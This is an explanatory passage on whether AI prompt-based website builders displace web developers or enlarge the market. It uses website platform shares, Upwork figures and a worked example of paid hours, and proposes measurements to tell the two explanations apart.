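If prompt-based builders were displacing other ways of making a site, they should be taking share of the web from WordPress and the hosted builders. GreenGeeks gives these shares for July 2026 but doesn't name a source.

| What the site runs on | Share of all websites |
|---|---|
| WordPress | 41.2% |
| Wix | 4.3% |
| Squarespace | 2.5% |
| Webflow | 0.8% |
| Framer | 0.2% |
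| No detectable content management system | 30.4% |

One month's shares can't show a trend, and even a series of them would be hard to interpret. Sites from Lovable and similar tools usually fall into the last row, along with hand-coded sites and those built with developers' frameworks, so a rise in that row could mean more generated sites or more hand-coded ones. Some AI builders, including the one GreenGeeks sells, produce WordPress sites, which add to the WordPress share. Wix also generates sites from prompts inside its own editor.

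New sites are also a small part of the total. If 5% of the web's sites were new each year and a fifth of those were generated, generated sites would make up 1% of all sites after a year. Researchers would learn more by sampling newly launched business sites and asking the owners how the sites were made.

### Does cheaper software create more work?

Advocates of expansion argue that when something gets cheaper, people buy more of it. A bakery that couldn't justify $3,000 for online cake orders might pay a developer $1,000 for them once AI has cut the developer's hours. This can raise total demand for developers, but only if the number of jobs grows enough:

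paid hours = paid projects × hours per project

Suppose a town's developers build 100 sites a year at 40 hours each, or 4,000 hours. If AI halves the hours per site, they need to build 200 sites a year to work the same hours. If they build 150, they produce 50% more sites but work 25% fewer hours. The number of websites can therefore rise while developers' work falls, even before counting site owners who generate their own.

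Demand for some work is growing. Upwork clients spent $112 million in the quarter on freelancers with AI skills, 55% (about $40 million) more than a year earlier. But clients spent $914 million on the platform in total, and Upwork's revenue still fell. A free software product can also grow without shrinking the original. Malo and colleagues tracked installations through Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on a Mac. Bruno, a free program for testing connections between pieces of software, reached 54% of the installations of its commercial rival, Postman, while Postman's installations also grew. But the surge in new apps has not raised total app use, so cheaper production doesn't guarantee more customers.

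The two explanations predict different results, so a clear test would be to follow businesses before and after they get access to prompt-based builders and compare them with similar businesses that adopt the tools later.

| What to measure | If generated sites displace developers | If they expand the market |
|---|---|---|
| What owners of generated sites did before | Many had a developer or a recent quote | Most had no site and no plans to pay for one |
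| Spending on developers in the next three years | Falls and stays lower | Recovers as owners pay for repairs, payments and bookings |
| Total paid hours of web development | Fall, even if the number of sites rises | Rise, because new projects outweigh the hours saved |
| Openings for beginners | Shrink more than openings for experienced developers | Grow along with the rest |

Owners' answers about what they would have done without AI are not very reliable, so the spending records matter more than the survey.

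Malo and colleagues propose similar checks for software products. If the argument is right, the share of in-house builders who say they are replacing a paid vendor should rise well above 18.6% by 2028, and by 2031 vendors whose products are easy to copy should be losing customers or cutting prices faster than other vendors. If agents keep improving and neither happens, customers must have been paying more for upkeep, support and trust than for code. A freelancer who sells five-page sites and then moves on to the next client offers little of that, so web developers could lose work even if software vendors keep their customers.
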